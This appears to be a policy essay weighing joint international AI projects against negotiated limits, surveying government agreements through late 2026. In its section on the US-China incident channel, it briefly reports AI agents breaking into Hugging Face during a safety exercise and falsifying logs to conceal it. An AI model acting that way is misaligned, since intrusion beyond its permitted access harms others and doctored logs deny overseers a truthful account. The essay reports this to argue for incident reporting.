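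When a shared project allows rival projects, the worst a cheating government can usually do is take more than it contributes. An exclusive project carries the same risk that governments fear in a ban, which is that a cheat could build the dangerous technology while everyone else holds back.

### Which would be easier to agree on

MacAskill tentatively judges a coalition project to be the most desirable of the feasible options, despite worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual it would be. MacAskill compares it with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations, but not with a ban. Belfield ranks an allied project against private and national ones, also leaving out a ban. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility.

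Neither judgement shows that governments would find it easier to build AGI together than to stop building it. MacAskill assumes that somebody will build AGI and considers which international arrangement would be worth having. Belfield's low feasibility ranking suggests that a project can be hard to form even among close allies and without a treaty clause against rivals.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) sees a more fundamental problem with a global project, which could need "a perhaps unprecedented level" of coordination among states. A successful project might become powerful relative to any one member, so few governments would want to create it. Finke considers making a global project the condition for relaxing a limit on AI training that NATO members and China have already accepted. If the project also needed a particular country to take part, that country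 could keep the limit in force by refusing. Everyone outside the project would still have to obey the limit.

Finke takes the limit for granted, so the paper does not show that a limit would be easier to negotiate than a project. However, it shows that putting a shared project at the end of a ban could make the ban harder to leave, which might discourage some governments from joining. Finke instead proposes that the ban expire after five years unless its members agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it for two more years. A member could withdraw after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre so far took to complete.

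An expiry date makes a ban easier to accept, as the promise of renegotiation did for Intelsat, because governments do not have to commit themselves before they know how the technology will develop. But as Finke points out, companies that expect a ban to end can use the time to prepare to race again.

There is a strong case for dropping the joint laboratory and negotiating limits directly, even though an invitation to build something together is more attractive. Governments are most likely to fund a new laboratory, which would spend years trying to catch up with private companies. To make a large difference to safety, a laboratory would need the leading companies to merge their work and slow down, which could be harder to arrange than an inspectorate. If what governments mainly lack is the will to enforce rules, rather than research, another laboratory would distract them. They could first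 agree on red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and then create a body to inspect for violations.

This argument is convincing about a laboratory without an exclusivity clause, but weaker about the order in which governments should act. The ozone treaties did begin with an agreement and add strict limits later, but the IAEA existed for 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work. A project could also create benefits that members could withhold from countries that break the red lines, as trade did for the Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons ban. The case for setting limits first is strongest if AI could become catastrophically dangerous within a few years, because a laboratory would take time to build and red lines could apply to existing companies.

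Rendall and colleagues think that an international agency and an international monopoly both face some of the obstacles that have long hindered control of atomic energy. Brundage agrees that the "CERN for AI" might fail as Baruch's plan did, but sees two important differences. Private companies developed frontier AI, while governments and armies developed the bomb. The chip supply is also highly concentrated, with a single Dutch company, ASML, making some of the machines needed for advanced chips. This concentration would help inspectors enforce a ban as much as it would help a shared project keep out rivals.

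Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than a proposal's design. MacAskill considers an international project more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself extremely fast, because they would accept larger sacrifices and other countries would make more serious threats to avoid being left behind. Those countries might withhold chipmaking equipment or start a rival project. But MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would be a more important reason to join.

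Scher and colleagues say their treaty does not yet have enough political will behind it, and they propose smaller first steps to build trust and transparency. They expect leaders to support a ban once those leaders understand the risk of extinction. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring overwhelming power and thinks the risk is manageable would have reasons to reject both a ban and a shared project, and to let the country's own companies continue their work.

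## What governments have agreed on AI up to December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no treaty limited how capable an AI system could be, and no group of governments was building frontier AI together. Neither of the institutions that the argument compares therefore exists yet for the most capable systems. Governments have taken many smaller steps, though:

| Type | Step | Who takes part | What they put in or accept | Legally binding? |
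|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | EuroHPC supercomputers, since 2018 | More than 30 countries, mostly in the European Union (EU) | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Yes, but with no limits on AI |
| Building | AI "gigafactories", announced February 2025 | The EU, its members and companies | A planned €20 billion fund | No limits on AI |
| Building | Alignment Project, July 2025 | Britain, Canada, companies and charities | £15 million at first, for safety research | No |
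| Building | RAISE research pilot, November 2025 | The EU | €107 million | No limits on AI |
| Restricting | EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | 27 countries | Risk checks on the most capable models | Yes |
| Restricting | Council of Europe convention on AI, opened September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Protection of human rights when using AI | Yes, for countries that ratify it, once in force |
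| Restricting | Pledge on military decisions, November 2026 | The United States and China | Human involvement, by the American account | No |
| Talking and assessing | Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests of AI models | No |
| Talking and assessing | United Nations panel and dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members, with 40 experts on the panel | Yearly reports and meetings | No |
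| Talking and assessing | World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 countries, including China and Russia | Training, joint research and exchange of technology | A treaty, but limiting AI is not among its priorities |
| Talking and assessing | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks, and warnings about serious incidents | No |

### Europe's computers and its "CERN for AI"

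Through EuroHPC, the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together and share the time on them. One of them, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By October 2025 EuroHPC had also chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that help researchers and small companies use such computers. Members can still buy any other computers they like.

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced that the EU would raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission likened the plan to a CERN for AI. If the chips were H100s, one gigafactory could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, just under the limit MacAskill would set for training outside an international project. That is enough for serious work, but it would not put Europe ahead of the leading companies. The American company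 xAI already had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis by mid-2025.

European leaders have also compared RAISE to CERN. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that pools computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science. Unlike CERN, it has no treaty of its own and no single site. It works through existing universities and laboratories and depends on EU research budgets that governments renegotiate every seven years.

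The lack of a single site is probably the least important of these differences, because a researcher in Lisbon can use a computer in Finland. Unstable funding is more serious, because a scientist deciding whether to leave a company for a public project needs to know that the project will still have computers in five years. A treaty like CERN's could make funding more stable, but it would not restrain rival projects without an exclusivity clause.

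The Alignment Project is much smaller, but it includes a leading developer. Britain's AI Security Institute started it to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control, and its first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues expect joint safety research of this kind to be easier than other initiatives. Anthropic could support it without sharing its most valuable work or slowing down.

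### Europe's binding law

The EU AI Act is the strongest evidence against the claim that governments will build AI together but not accept limits on it. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

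The EU AI Act does not cap the size of training runs, and it exempts military and national security uses. Even so, 27 countries gave an international body real power over frontier AI before the Commission announced the AI gigafactories.

EU governments could do this partly because the EU already existed. A large enough majority of them can pass a law that binds the rest, whereas a reluctant country could stay out of a new treaty. The argument depends on there being no authority above states that can make them join, which is partly false inside the EU.

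The rules on frontier models also mostly affect American and Chinese companies. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. They got some concessions but not the change they wanted. Their resistance fits the premise that states object most to limits on options they hope to use themselves.

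The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has produced a separate AI treaty. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national security, gives governments much freedom in how they regulate companies, and sets no limit on how powerful AI may become.

### The call for red lines

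In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons, and on strong means of enforcement.

Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have no such agreement.

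Fifteen months is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Even the IAEA, which limited almost nothing at first, took nearly four years to set up. The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence about whether red lines are possible in the longer run. The American objection is more informative, because the United States objected to central control in general and not to any particular red line.

### Scientific panels and safety institutes

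The United States has also opposed a UN body that cannot restrict anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly dialogue among governments on AI and a scientific panel of 40 members who serve as individuals. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI and may not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

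The United States has been more willing to work with a smaller group. It hosted the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The members' staff test the same AI models, starting with one of Meta's Llama models, and compare results to find out why two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

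The network's shared tests could later help an inspectorate, much as the early IAEA's work did. But China is not a member, and the network cannot make a company hand over a model. The American and British institutes get early access to some frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any EU member.

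A council of members will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. WAICO's priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the United Nations. SESEC also lists joint research among WAICO's activities. The agreement mentions safety, but it stresses respect for national sovereignty, and members have not agreed to limit their own AI.

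WAICO formed faster than CERN or the IAEA did. A country with little AI of its own might get training and cheaper technology, and gives up almost nothing by joining. But the benefits are still modest. *What is WAICO?*, in Financial Express, reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year among all of them.

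WAICO is also not fully working yet. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (November 2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries", as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the two great powers are forming separate groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among countries it trusts. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Both groups offer members something useful, and neither would slow the other side down.

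### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their summaries of the meeting, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

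The US and Chinese governments had no dialogue on AI under President Trump until he and Xi agreed to start one at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says that trade negotiators took over most of the coordination. They already met often, but their involvement linked AI safety more closely to the dispute over chip exports.

In September, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line". Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the most important dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The White House announced the incident line and a "super intelligence" dialogue a few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

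China published almost the same words the next day, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term.

Neither government has said publicly who will run the channel or what each must report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreement on when to notify each other. A likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The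 agents falsified logs to hide what they had done.

In Barrett's scheme, setting up such a channel is mostly a coordination problem. Neither government wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack, so both gain from having a way to ask. But a government that sends a warning also reveals to a rival that something has gone wrong, and perhaps how, so it may be tempted to send the warning late. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

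Trump ruled out anything much larger as the September summit ended. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" or sharing its technology. He explained that the country was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

Trump's remark is a problem for the argument that a shared project is easier to arrange than a ban. A government that believes it is winning can object to both a joint laboratory and a ban because either would end its lead. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead stops sharing. The remark is only one statement by one president, but it came from the government whose participation would matter most.

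### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the dialogue should let the two countries share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres.

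The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise may be broader, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break it but perhaps not the second.

China's account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limit on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. No written statement from the talks contains the pledge Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

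The 2024 pledge covered only nuclear weapons, but each government could cite the other's written statement. If China accepts Bessent's version of the Shenzhen pledge, that pledge covers far more but would be much easier to deny.

The pledge would also be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. From outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer ordered by itself, and an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute exercises almost no judgment. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the systems that each country uses to command its forces. That puts the pledge in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, which consists of limits whose inspection would reveal too much.

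Trump gave mixed signals about going further. He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). At the same summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend.

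### A request to build the means of slowing down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The letter is not an official step, but it suggests that a shared project could lead to a limit, because governments would build the tools together and the tools would make a later limit possible.

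Good precedents for this include the joint measurement of nuclear tests in 1988 and the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. For AI, a useful tool might confirm how much computation a data centre had used for training without revealing the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would raise the chance of catching a cheat while exposing fewer secrets.

Such work would also cost little compared with a frontier laboratory, and a government could take part without deciding whether it ever wanted to slow down. But rivals know what the tools are for. If Washington believes, as Trump said in September, that China wants to stop American progress, it may see even a joint research programme on monitoring as the first step towards a limit. The test ban network also had a negotiated treaty behind it.

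### Whether the record favours building

The table lists four steps to build something and three to restrict something. Three of the four building steps are EU programmes with overlapping members and budgets, and counting them as one leaves two steps to build and three to restrict. Neither count means much, because the rows range from a binding law to a remark on television.

Shared projects lead much more clearly on funding, with tens of billions of euros promised or spent, but limits don't require chips or buildings. Limits have more legal force, because the EU AI Act gives officials more power over frontier AI than any of the shared projects does.

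None of the steps toward building AI jointly includes the American or the Chinese government, and none combines the work of the leading developers. Europe's governments had good reasons to pool their money, since they were behind, could not easily catch up alone, and gave up little by sharing. Intelsat's early members were in much the same position. The European programmes therefore support the argument as it applies to trailing countries, but are little evidence of what a leading country would accept.

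The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for warnings and, if Bessent is right, on a promise about military decisions. The two agreements came within two months of each other. The channel is a small thing to build and the promise is a form of restraint, but neither requires a government to give up its lead, reveal its secrets or change what its companies are doing.
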